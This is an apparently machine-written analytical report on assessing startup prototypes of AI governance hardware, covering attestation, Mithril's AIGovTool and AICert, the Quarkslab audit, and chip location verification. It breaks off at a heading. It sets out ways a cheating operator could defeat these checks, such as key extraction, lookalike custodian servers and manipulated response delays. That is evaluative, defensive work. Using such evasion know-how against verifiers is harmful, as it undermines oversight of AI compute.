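# Judging How Close Startup Prototypes of AI Governance Hardware Are to Use Against an Adversary

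## What a prototype has to prove, and five questions to ask of it

Governance hardware is hardware or firmware that produces evidence of how someone uses AI chips, or limits that use, for a regulator or treaty partner. The idea relies on the fact that developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and come from a handful of manufacturers. Unlike data and algorithms, chips can't be copied at almost no cost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes hardware that could report what a chip has been computing, how many chips share a cluster and where a chip is, or refuse to run without a valid license. Prototype builders also want to show which model a server has loaded and whether anyone has opened the case.

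Most of this hardware is at an early stage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sort the ways of checking an AI agreement into six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. One layer uses security features inside the chip, two use devices attached from outside (network taps and sensors for things like power draw), and three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect cheats to find ways around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. They ask for pilot programs and for red teams, which try to break a system and report how far they got. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

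Small organizations do much of the building, including startups such as Mithril Security, TamperSec and Lucid Computing, engineering companies such as Amodo Design, and loose research teams. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists affiliations ranging from an Oxford hardware-governance lab and the nonprofit SaferAI to RWTH Aachen University. Few of these people design AI chips. They attach things to other companies' chips or wrap things around them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even testing tamper protection on AI hardware may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation.

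### A server that signs a statement

Suppose a company tells a regulator that one of its servers runs model M, which has passed a safety evaluation. Baker and colleagues describe these roles with two terms from computer security. The company is the prover, which operates the chips and makes a claim about them. The regulator is the verifier, which checks the claim and does not trust the company.

The server can help if it has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose contents the hardware shields from the machine's owner and operating system. The TEE holds a private signing key. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of its firmware and software, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes. The software then loads the model and hashes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The TEE signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains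 both hashes, the chip's identity and a random number the regulator has just sent. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, compares the hashes with those of the approved software and of M, and checks that the statement contains the random number it sent, which shows that the statement is new.

This kind of technology is already in everyday use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and that many multiplayer games rely on a hardware module to stop cheating.

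Even with a valid signature, the regulator has to trust that the key never left the chip, that the software hashed the same weights it then used, and that the model answering users is still the one that was in memory when the server signed. The signature also does not rule out a second server that signs nothing.

### When the owner is the suspect

The ordinary security problem looks different because the protections serve the machine's owner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out how a developer can protect its own models from thieves with specially constructed rooms, double-door vestibules that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, racks shielded against radio leakage, and accelerators that run only signed code.

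Adversarial deployment means use on equipment held by a prover who may have the motive, money and time to cheat. Here the same walls work against the verifier, because the company controls the room, employs the guards and orders the spare parts. It can spend months working on one chip between inspections, and it has no reason to report a flaw it finds. Under the convention CNAS follows, a company counts as an adversary even if it is only trying to avoid a regulation.

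The number of devices an attacker must compromise also depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants model weights may need to break only one. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) that an owner who wants to escape limits on a whole data center may have to modify thousands or millions. Their proposed design puts an auditable processor beside the AI chip to monitor its work and seals both inside an enclosure that guards against tampering.

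### Who might cheat, and how hard they would try

A threat model specifies which attackers, with what access and resources, a device should withstand. Petrie and Aarne write separate threat models for different uses of the same hardware.

For domestic oversight, Petrie and Aarne assume a developer that will break the rules only if it can avoid detection. It may run its own data center or rent chips through a cloud provider. They expect only a small trusted group to take part, because any employee might blow the whistle. If inspectors arrive at random, the company can tamper with a few devices at most and might report those as lost. Firmware flaws suit such a company because it can plausibly deny having known about them. Petrie and Aarne cite the precedent of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

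In treaty verification, the adversary may be a state. A state that cheats still has to hide it, since an open violation would leave nothing to verify, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It may also have helped design or manufacture the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure deliberately made vulnerable to one specific type of laser attack, and they concede that it may be very hard to protect confidently against planted weaknesses like this.

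Treaty enforcement demands even more of the hardware, which must keep a state within the treaty's limits after the state has openly withdrawn. The state can have thousands of experts look for a flaw and then exploit it on all its chips. A seal that only records tampering is useless against an owner who no longer cares what inspectors find, so the device has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

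Against the signing server, the first attacker exploits a bug in the approved software to swap the model after it is hashed. The second extracts the signing key in a laboratory and issues validly signed statements for a machine that runs whatever the state wants. The third ignores the regulator's request, which attestation cannot prevent.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) instead ranks attackers by their means. Commercial firms mostly attack logic, by exploiting weak firmware checks and errors in license code or by arranging workloads to fool a classifier. Well-resourced non-state groups can also carry out selective physical attacks, such as recovering a key from small changes in power draw or disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks a license. States have failure-analysis laboratories, where specialists can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits with an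 ion beam.

One scheme is based on what attackers are willing to let others see and the other on what they are able to do, and a usable threat model needs both. The two sources also differ on whether the laboratory attacks could scale. Ansari thinks they will not, because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor added at the design stage or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Petrie and Aarne leave open the possibility that a state could make the physical attack routine, depending on the attack's success rate and the equipment, time and money needed for each chip. Settling this will require someone to carry out the attack on a batch of units and time it.

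### Five questions

At a demonstration, the operator is usually friendly and the builders have picked the workload. The table lists five questions about what such a demonstration doesn't test. For each question, it shows how to grade the answers and which document would support a strong one.

| Question | Weak answer | Middling answer | Strong answer | Document to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the builders released code and designs? | A video or a white paper | Source code for some parts, with no way to rebuild the version in use | Code, circuit designs and build instructions that let an outsider reproduce the version in use | A public repository with a numbered release whose build yields the same hash as the device's firmware |
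| Who audited which version? | "Independently audited," with no report | A named firm's report on one part or on an earlier version | A report that names the software version and hardware revision, lists the flaws and covers a retest after repairs | The full audit report, including its scope |
| Which attacker do the builders assume? | "Secure" or "tamper-proof" | A list of attacks, with nothing on who carries them out or with what budget | A named attacker with stated access, money, time and aim, plus a list of exclusions | A threat model with a date earlier than the tests |
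| Is physical access in scope? | No mention, or an exclusion in small print | In scope, but only the builders' own staff have tried | Outsiders received units, tools and time, and reported how far they got | A red-team report with hours, equipment and number of units |
| Did it run on live workloads? | One unit on a bench, running a test job | Data-center hardware running realistic jobs that the builders chose | A cluster serving its real users for weeks, with figures for slowdown, faults and false alarms | An operating log that the data-center operator confirms |

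Released code helps the verifier look for flaws and helps the prover check that the device is not spying. Petrie and Aarne's design goals for FlexHEG accordingly rule out surveillance backdoors and deliberate security flaws, and they require that third parties can check the system. Outsiders can also find flaws in open code. For example, Project Veraison publishes reference software for the verifier's side of attestation, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), independent research from the Tyche Institute, identifies a weakness in how its schemes establish that a statement is fresh. In the server example, the regulator's random number serves this purpose. If this kind of check fails, a company may be able to replay an old, honest statement for a machine that has since changed.

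Open designs show what the builders meant to make, but not whether the chip on the board matches them. That problem gets worse as the attacker gets stronger. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip layout with its published design as an open research challenge. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

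Audits can go out of date quickly. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of FlexHEG, suggests that the secure processor could require new firmware every three months and block the chip without it. On that schedule, an audit of the spring version would be of limited use by autumn. The first thing to look for in an audit report is therefore the version number, and the second is which parts the auditors didn't examine. A firm may have read every line of the server's signing software but never looked at the firmware underneath, and the company could still describe its device as "audited" on its website. Under a treaty, if one state helped to build the device, the other will want its own auditors.

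Cankaya and colleagues offer a good example, on paper, of a clear account of the attacker. They specify a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world and send the verifier a hash of everything that passes. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate secure facility check it against the prover's declarations. They state that they do not try to solve the physical monitoring needed to ensure that no traffic bypasses the device. If the prover has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, then *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1 percent of records false and 3,200 challenges, the probability is 96 percent. This result does not depend on the total volume of traffic, which helps a verifier facing a huge data center, but it does depend on the prover having no second cable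 that bypasses the device. At the time of the paper the device was only a specification, and they estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration unit in a few months. They therefore give a strong answer to the third question but do not answer the last two.

Security claims borrowed from commercial products tend not to cover attackers with physical access. CNAS notes that vendors do not typically design such products to withstand a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware, and Ansari says that confidential-computing systems, the commercial family that includes TEEs, generally place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The usual remedy is tamper protection. *Tamper-evident* hardware leaves a trace that an inspector can find afterward. *Tamper-responsive* hardware reacts immediately by deleting its secrets or even destroying itself. *Open Problems in Technical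 AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper protection works in practice as limited, and AI chips are hard to seal because heat has to escape and very fast data connections have to pass through the enclosure.

A prototype whose threat model leaves out physical access can still be useful if people guard the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include on-chip verification. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient begins with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. A device that a patient attacker with a microscope could defeat might be adequate where inspectors are always present, but its builders could not then claim that it replaces the inspectors.

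Tampering is hard to detect in a data center running live workloads, because hardware fails often and repairs can require a technician to open a server. Petrie and Aarne recount the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. If the enclosure reacts to technicians and thieves alike, it will send the verifier many false alarms or, if it is the self-disabling kind, ruin expensive chips. A bench test with one unit will not expose this problem or give a good measure of the burden on the operator, which decides whether anyone adopts the device. Petrie and Aarne guess that added cost becomes significant at 1 to 2 percent in typical use, at 5 percent where regulation calls for the device, and at 20 percent if it has high-level backing.

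### Why a readiness level is not enough

Engineers have a standard measure of maturity, the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA developed and other agencies and companies have since adopted. The scale has nine levels, from basic principles at level 1, through a component that works in the laboratory at level 4, to a system with a record of successful operation at level 9. A TRL alone is not enough to judge these prototypes.

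The problem is that the scale grades how well a device works in an environment. Heat, vibration and radiation do not change in response to the engineers' design, but an opponent studies the design, looks for a case the tests left out, and tries it. The signing server could produce correct statements for honest operators for ten years and deserve a nine, and the first operator to extract its key would still defeat it.

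Ansari adapts TRLs into a four-point scale for 20 governance mechanisms, with "currently deployable" at the top for levels 7 to 9. Software that recognizes AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic earns that top rating for its 95 percent accuracy, but only in cooperative environments. Against an operator who disguises the work, it drops to "near-term," because nobody has systematically tested it under deliberate evasion. Remote attestation is also rated near-term with commercial TEEs, but it still needs research and development to reach what Ansari calls governance grade. In both cases the technology is the same and the rating changes with the opponent, so the threat model has to be chosen before the rating. A TRL is still a fair summary of the answer to the fifth question, whether the prototype runs outside the laboratory, but it doesn't record the answers to the other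 four.

### One component, one version

Each answer holds only for the component and version examined. A clean audit of the server's signing software does not cover the firmware, the chip, the enclosure or next month's update. Strong answers about some parts also don't make up for a weak one. Baker and colleagues observe that a prover who wants to avoid detection will target the part of the checking least likely to catch a violation, so the whole scheme's chance of catching one is roughly the chance at its weakest part. If the five strong answers are about five different components, every component may still be open to attack in some other way.

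In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described the early FlexHEG prototype as an ongoing effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with fully open hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit. They wrote that they did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. If built as planned, the prototype does well on openness but is, by their own account, weak against physical access. A later version with a hardened enclosure would need its own audit and red team.

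## Open code and a partial audit: Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris startup, published a proof of concept for leasing an AI model to someone the owner does not trust. FLI's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) calls the owner the custodian and the other party the borrower. The borrower wants to run the model on its own machines, where it could normally copy the weights without the custodian finding out. The partners wanted to guarantee that the borrower could not access the weights, that the custodian would receive trustworthy usage figures, and that the custodian could switch the model off. The borrower is therefore the prover and the custodian is the verifier.

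### From packaging to shutdown

The protection comes from Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a TEE that Intel builds into some of its server processors. The protected region is called an enclave. Mithril named its leasing software AIGovTool. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how a lease runs:

1. The custodian packages the serving software for an enclave, with the usage limits written into the code, and ships it to the borrower on a server with an Intel Xeon processor. The package does not contain the model yet.
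2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets a budget, which is the number of queries the borrower's users may make.
3. The borrower starts the enclave, which contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation with a hash of the code it has loaded.
4. The custodian's server checks the attestation and agrees on an encryption key with the enclave, so that nobody else can decrypt what follows.
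5. The custodian sends the weights.
6. When a user sends a query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that some budget remains. If it does, the enclave runs the model and returns the result. If not, the user has to wait for the custodian to grant more.
7. To end the lease, the custodian shuts down its own server. The enclave can no longer get approval, so every later query fails.

The off-switch works by withholding permission, so the borrower gains nothing by unplugging the network cable.

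The usage figures are cruder because the custodian sees only a count of queries. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Each X-ray takes about the same amount of computing, so the count is a fair measure of computing used. It would be a poor measure for a chatbot, because queries can range from a single line to a whole book.

The second and third guarantees depend on the first. Like Petrie and Aarne's weight thief, a borrower needs to break only one device to extract the weights, and can then run them on another machine with no budget or switch.

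FLI called the proof of concept "not necessarily deployable as is," because it ran on CPUs, which limited its performance, and because specific hardware attacks still needed mitigation. FLI also imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries. A state borrower could afford a laboratory, so the hardware attacks that FLI left for later would be the main threat. The two write-ups name the borrower as the attacker but do not specify its budget, time or equipment, so they only partly answer the question about the threat model.

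The demonstration didn't test physical access either. Mithril's instructions for trying the software use machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which stay in Microsoft's hands, whereas the borrower in the scenario has the server in its own building. There were also no real users, so the answer to the last of the five questions is weak too.

### What Quarkslab examined

AIGovTool builds on BlindAI, Mithril's earlier software for running models inside SGX enclaves. FLI mentions in its announcement that Quarkslab, a cybersecurity firm, had audited BlindAI. This is correct, but a reader could easily think the audit covered the leasing system.

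Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023) describes a 40-day audit by Quarkslab between January and March 2023. Quarkslab examined version 0.0.2 of blindai-preview, which Mithril later merged into BlindAI under the name BlindAI Core. Mithril notes that the audit did not cover the BlindAI API or the company's work on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The full report, numbered 23-03-1142, is in the BlindAI code repository.

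The auditors, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), studied known attacks on SGX, wrote a threat model, and tested the server side of BlindAI against it. The threat model included "man-at-the-end" attacks, in which the attacker controls the machine that runs the software, as a borrower would. They found one vulnerability of low severity and seven weaknesses they classed as informational, none of them critical or exploitable.

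The one vulnerability let a user crash the server by uploading models until its memory ran out. Mithril moved uploads to a separate port for administrators. It did not address other denial-of-service attacks, reasoning that Intel does not promise availability for SGX and that Mithril's own threat model excludes it. That choice is defensible for a private AI service. In the leasing system, though, an outage at the custodian's server acts as the off-switch, so anyone who can take that server offline can disable every leased model.

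One of the informational findings was that BlindAI used a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, that was always zero. This is less serious than it sounds. The nonce passes between BlindAI's enclave and Intel's quoting enclave, the component on the same machine that signs attestations. It is not the random challenge that the regulator sends in the signing-server example. According to Intel's source code, which Mithril cited, whoever verifies the signature will catch a fake quoting enclave anyway because the fake lacks the signing key. Mithril kept the zero and added a comment to the code.

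Another finding concerned rouille, the library BlindAI used to handle web requests. Programmers usually write such libraries assuming that the operating system is trustworthy. With SGX, an attacker may control the operating system, which decides when each of the enclave's threads runs. A bug that depends on precise timing is very hard to exploit over a network, but much easier to exploit for an attacker who controls the timing. Mithril had picked rouille because it was short enough to review and avoided the kind of code most prone to memory errors, but accepted that it probably had bugs that a larger and more widely used library did not.

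The most important gap in the audit is the client, which Quarkslab did not test. In BlindAI, the client is the program that checks the attestation. Goudarzi and colleagues warned that it needed hardening because it "can easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors." A separate finding was that the launcher Mithril used would, by default, start an unsigned enclave in debug mode, which lets outsiders read the enclave's memory. Mithril replied that this was not a security problem because the client checks for debug mode. The verifier therefore relies on a check in the untested client.

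The leasing features came later still. According to the repository record for Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), the project was created on July 25, 2023, about four months after the audit ended. The table compares the parts of the leasing system with the audit. The middle column lists attacks an auditor would want to try, but nobody has shown that they work.

| Part of the leasing system | What a cheating borrower might try | Did Quarkslab test it? |
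|---|---|---|
| BlindAI server | Exploit a bug to read the weights | Yes, version 0.0.2 |
| Software that checks attestations | Get it to accept a fake enclave or one in debug mode | No, the client was out of scope |
| Query budget | Restart the enclave to reset the count, or run several enclaves on one budget | No, AIGovTool came after the audit |
| Connection to the custodian's server | Set up a lookalike server that approves every query | No, AIGovTool came after the audit |
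| Intel processor | Read protected memory or extract a signing key | No, the auditors reviewed known attacks but tested BlindAI's software |

The lookalike server shows why the audit of BlindAI does not carry over to the lease. BlindAI's user has to verify that they are connected to a real enclave, but in a lease the enclave also has to verify that it is connected to the real custodian, because the borrower controls the network between them. If the added code gets this check wrong, the lease fails even if all of BlindAI's code is correct.

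Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a newer and broader audit, in which the security firm reviewed a Meta service that runs AI requests inside TEEs. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partially. It left eight of low or informational severity open and gave a written reason for each. Trail of Bits still lists physical security among the harder problems for such systems. The number of issues is weak evidence of which company wrote better software, but Meta's auditors did review the service it was about to launch.

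Mithril described the result more favorably than the audit did. In *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, Lauverjat wrote that BlindAI Core had "successfully passed," but this audit, unlike a formal certification, had no pass mark. BlindAI does fairly well on the second of the five questions because it has a named audit firm, a version number, a list of findings and a public report. AIGovTool's result is middling at best, because the audit covers only an earlier version of one of its parts.

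### What an outsider can check

FLI and Mithril released AIGovTool with a demonstration and technical documentation, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. This release provides better evidence about the software than most white papers do.

Open code is especially useful with SGX because the verifier can choose to accept only an enclave whose code has a particular hash. The other option is to accept any enclave that a particular company has signed. Mithril chose the hash, arguing that the other policy would make users blindly trust all the software Mithril produced. An outsider can read the source code, build it and compute the hash of the result. If that hash matches the one in the attestation, the server has loaded the code that the outsider read. This only works if the same source code gives exactly the same program each time someone builds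 it.

The outsider can then look for a hidden way to export the weights, confirm that the enclave requests approval before each query, and try the attacks in the table. A borrower can check that the enclave does not send its users' data to the custodian.

None of this reveals anything about the processor. Intel designs the circuits, writes the low-level code that runs on them, and vouches for the keys that sign attestations. If an attacker extracts one of those keys, as in the signing-server example, the hashes will still match. Mithril knew about this kind of problem and analyzed a claimed key extraction in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*. BlindAI can also run in a simulated mode without the hardware protection, which helps with studying the code. A successful run in that mode is no evidence that the enclave keeps anyone out.

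### AICert and the origin of a model

The partners' second project, AICert, was a system for verifying how a developer trained a model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that nobody can confirm a developer's account of a training run by repeating it, because the same code and data can produce different weights the second time. AICert instead records the run as it happens. The developer receives a certificate, called an AI bill of materials, that ties the finished weights to the code, data and computing power used to produce them.

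AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers contain. A TPM holds signing keys and a set of registers that software cannot simply overwrite. To record something, the software sends the TPM a hash of it, and the TPM computes

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the new item),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every item and on the order in which they arrived. A program that loads later cannot erase the record of an earlier one.

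According to the documentation for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), registers 0 to 3 record the server's firmware, and register 4 records the core of the operating system, including its network rules. Registers 12 and 13 would record extra startup commands and system extensions, and must stay at zero. The TPM signs the values, and the developer's software compares them with the expected ones before it sends any work. The base model and the dataset must each have a fixed version. AICert downloads them, cuts the training program off from the outside, fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset), and returns the weights with the certificate. The sample configuration fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the default machine is an Azure server with an Nvidia A100 chip.

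A valid certificate is evidence that a known set of software turned a particular model and dataset into a particular set of weights. That would be useful to a regulator, who otherwise has only the developer's word. But the certificate identifies the dataset only by a hash, which does not describe its contents. A verifier who wants to know whether the dataset contains copyrighted books or examples that plant a backdoor has to obtain the data and inspect it.

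Aguirre and Millet go further in one passage, where they write that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors." This contradicts their more accurate list of limitations, where they say that the project does not yet address poisoned models and datasets. According to the documentation, AICert also does not check the training code or data for threats.

The certificate has other limits. AICert records only the base model's version, not what its makers put into it. The certificate can't rule out uncertified runs on other machines, so a low figure for computing power doesn't show that the developer's total is low. It also doesn't show how the model behaves, or that the developer later offers the same model to the public, which the signing server would have to verify.

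The TPM records what the server loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program may leave the TPM's registers unchanged. AICert relies on a virtual TPM that the cloud provider supplies, so the verifier is trusting Microsoft. That is sensible if the developer rents from Azure and cannot touch the servers, but a developer with its own data center would be supplying the virtual TPM used to check its own servers.

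AICert's code is also open under Apache 2.0, but it does worse than BlindAI on the other questions. Aguirre and Millet state that no third party had audited it, nobody had tested its robustness, and it worked only for fine-tuning. The documentation tells readers not to use it in production.

### After Mithril moved on

Mithril's article on AIGovTool already describes BlindAI as no longer maintained. AIGovTool's repository last changed on November 30, 2023, the day FLI announced the project, and as of April 2025 nobody had publicly forked it on GitHub. The last recorded change to Mithril Security's *blindai* (2022) was in March 2024. Mithril's last recorded change to AICert was in June 2024, a month before FLI published the article presenting it.

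Mithril's founder, Daniel Huynh, had already announced in early 2024 that the company's resources would go into LaVague, a tool for automating tasks on the web. H Company, a Paris startup that builds AI agents, bought Mithril later that year. H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, confirmed the purchase in Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) and said that H had wanted Mithril's security expertise and staff. In an earlier article, Sifted reported from two unnamed sources that the deal closed in the second half of 2024. Huynh joined H with part of his team and, according to one source, has since left. Neither H nor anyone else appears to have taken over the governance code.

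There also seems to be no public report of anyone building AIGovTool recently. Someone who tried would depend on several outside services. The instructions for the audited program, Mithril Security's *blindai-preview*, have the user download a ready-made copy from Mithril's account and run it on one particular type of Azure machine. Mithril Security's *Threat model* for BlindAI lists Intel's attestation software and a service that stores copies of Intel's certificates as parts the system needs. A verifier can use these to check a signature without asking Mithril, so attestation could outlast the company if Intel keeps issuing up-to-date certificates for the processor and somebody runs the storage service. It is uncertain whether the 2023 software can still complete an attestation until someone tries it on a suitable machine.

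Abandonment matters more for security software than for most code, because people keep finding flaws in the parts it uses. Quarkslab found that BlindAI relied on a data-encoding library whose author had stopped maintaining it. Mithril responded by keeping its own copy and promising to update it. Mithril has since stopped work on BlindAI, so the whole program is now unmaintained.

The license allows a regulator or another startup to adopt and repair the code. But every repair changes the enclave's hash, so the new maintainer would have to publish the new hash and persuade verifiers to accept it. The repaired code would also need a new audit covering the attestation checks, the query budget and the off-switch, which the earlier audit left out.

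## Checking where a chip is: response times and GPU fingerprints

Sometimes a regulator only wants to know which country a chip is in. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and smugglers evade these restrictions by buying through shell companies in countries where the chips are legal. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a CNAS estimate that about 100,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024, though the true figure could be from tens of thousands to a million.

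GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals often fail to get through data-center walls, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Instead, the report recommends timing how long a chip takes to reply.

### How far away a reply can come from

The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.

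Suppose the round trip takes time *t* and no signal can travel faster than *v*. If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal has to cover at least 2*d*, so 2*d* ≤ *vt*, and therefore

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

Light in a vacuum travels 300 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 ms after the request was sent comes from at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 400 km.

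A strict bound uses the larger figure because the verifier doesn't know whether the reply traveled through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. If signing took no time, a chip 550 km away could reply over a straight radio link in about 3.7 ms, and the fiber formula would wrongly place it within 370 km. The 600 km bound for a 4 ms reply holds for any link the owner uses.

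Anything that slows the reply weakens the bound. Each millisecond that the chip spends on signing adds 150 km to the maximum distance it could be away. Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Light could travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back in about 133 ms, so a reply that takes 356 ms doesn't rule out any location on Earth. After some experiments with real response times, IAPS guessed that the vacuum bound might fail to confirm an honest chip's location in more than half of cases.

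The nearer the closest forbidden place is, the tighter the bound has to be. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrives within about 0.67 ms. IAPS suggests that Africa and South America would each need only a few landmarks, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for every major city.

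Many schemes estimate the location instead. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes one in which landmarks first send each other timed messages to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. They then contact the chip about 20 times, keep the fastest reply and combine their results. The note cites studies that achieved accuracy of about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

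An estimate is more precise than a strict bound but easier to fool, because it assumes that the chip's connection behaves like the connections used for calibration. An owner can speed up replies by renting a private fiber line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line between Gdansk and Kaliningrad would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. An owner can also delay replies. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

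The design note is more optimistic, arguing that added delay only widens the area where the chip might be. AI Frontiers points out that a suspiciously wide area could itself alert regulators. Delay can only widen the area if the verifier uses a strict bound, but an owner can sometimes shift an estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. The verifier therefore has to choose between a bound that many honest owners can't meet and an estimate that a well-funded cheat can shift.

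### A nearby key is not always a nearby chip

The time limit applies to whatever machine signed the reply. If the key exists only inside the chip, the owner can't move the chip and leave a decoy in its place undetected, because the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the chip and wait for the signature, and the extra distance would delay the reply. But if the owner has extracted the key, a cheap computer in the approved data center can sign immediately while the chip works in another country. The landmark would then accurately measure the response time of that computer instead of the chip.

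Timing can therefore show that the key's holder is nearby, but not that the key is still in the chip the manufacturer put it in. That also requires the chip to keep its key from someone with physical access. IAPS assumes the chip can do this and leaves the question to other research. James Petrie, who also works on FlexHEG, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract it. They add that advanced physical attacks are usually out of scope, including for Nvidia's confidential-computing features.

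If every chip has its own key and the regulator checks them all, a smuggler has to extract every key, so the work grows with the number of chips, as it does for the data-center owner Petrie and Aarne describe. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers move anything from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time.

The server's CPU is another weak point, because most GPUs can't run the exchange with the landmark themselves and rely on the CPU to do it. The design note specifies that the CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU can sign them itself, the exchange locates the CPU rather than the GPU, and the owner can remove the GPU and ship it abroad without affecting the result.

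### What Lucid Computing has shown

Lucid Computing is a startup that works on verification for AI hardware. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists location verification among the products the company is "currently developing." One target for its planned outside red-team project is to detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location. The plan does not specify how far the GPUs would have to move for the system to detect the change, so it is unclear whether the system could catch a move across a nearby border.

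Lucid Computing's technical guide, *Independent Attestation Verification*, is more detailed but covers a different step. It explains how a customer can check attestations from Nvidia H100 or newer GPUs, and from Intel and AMD processors, against the manufacturers' own certificates without trusting Lucid. The guide doesn't describe a location test or give a location error.

Both documents are company statements. Lucid's location product appears to have no published outside test and no public error figure for any hardware.

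Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the general method on H100s, using landmark servers on Google's cloud, but does not name the builder or give a margin of error. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, also states that working prototypes exist on H100s. Neither account is evidence about Lucid's product. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has developed optional location software that also relies on network delay.

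A funder's request gives a useful standard for these claims. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on governance hardware and described the location prototype it wanted to see. The prototype should:

- place landmark servers in strategic locations
- communicate securely with leading Nvidia GPUs
- locate them to within about 100 to 500 km
- withstand sophisticated attempts to fake a location
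- show that the method could work at scale across data centers.

Longview Philanthropy also listed gaps in an earlier prototype, whose builder it did not name. The prototype relied on a trusted CPU. Its resistance to key extraction and its accuracy against an owner who manipulates delays still needed assessment. The public accounts of H100 demonstrations support the first two items on the list. They don't include a measured error, results from an attack or a trial across several data centers.

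The accuracy target is also harder to meet than it looks. Longview Philanthropy suggested reducing the earlier prototype's latency to less than 5 ms. If that means the whole round trip, the fiber formula gives 500 km, the upper end of the target, but the vacuum formula gives 750 km. A strict bound of 500 km from one landmark would require a reply within 3.3 ms. Overlapping the circles from several landmarks could narrow the area, but only if enough of the landmarks are close to the chip.

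The cost of a landmark network is uncertain too. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might cost less.

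### Recognizing a GPU without a key

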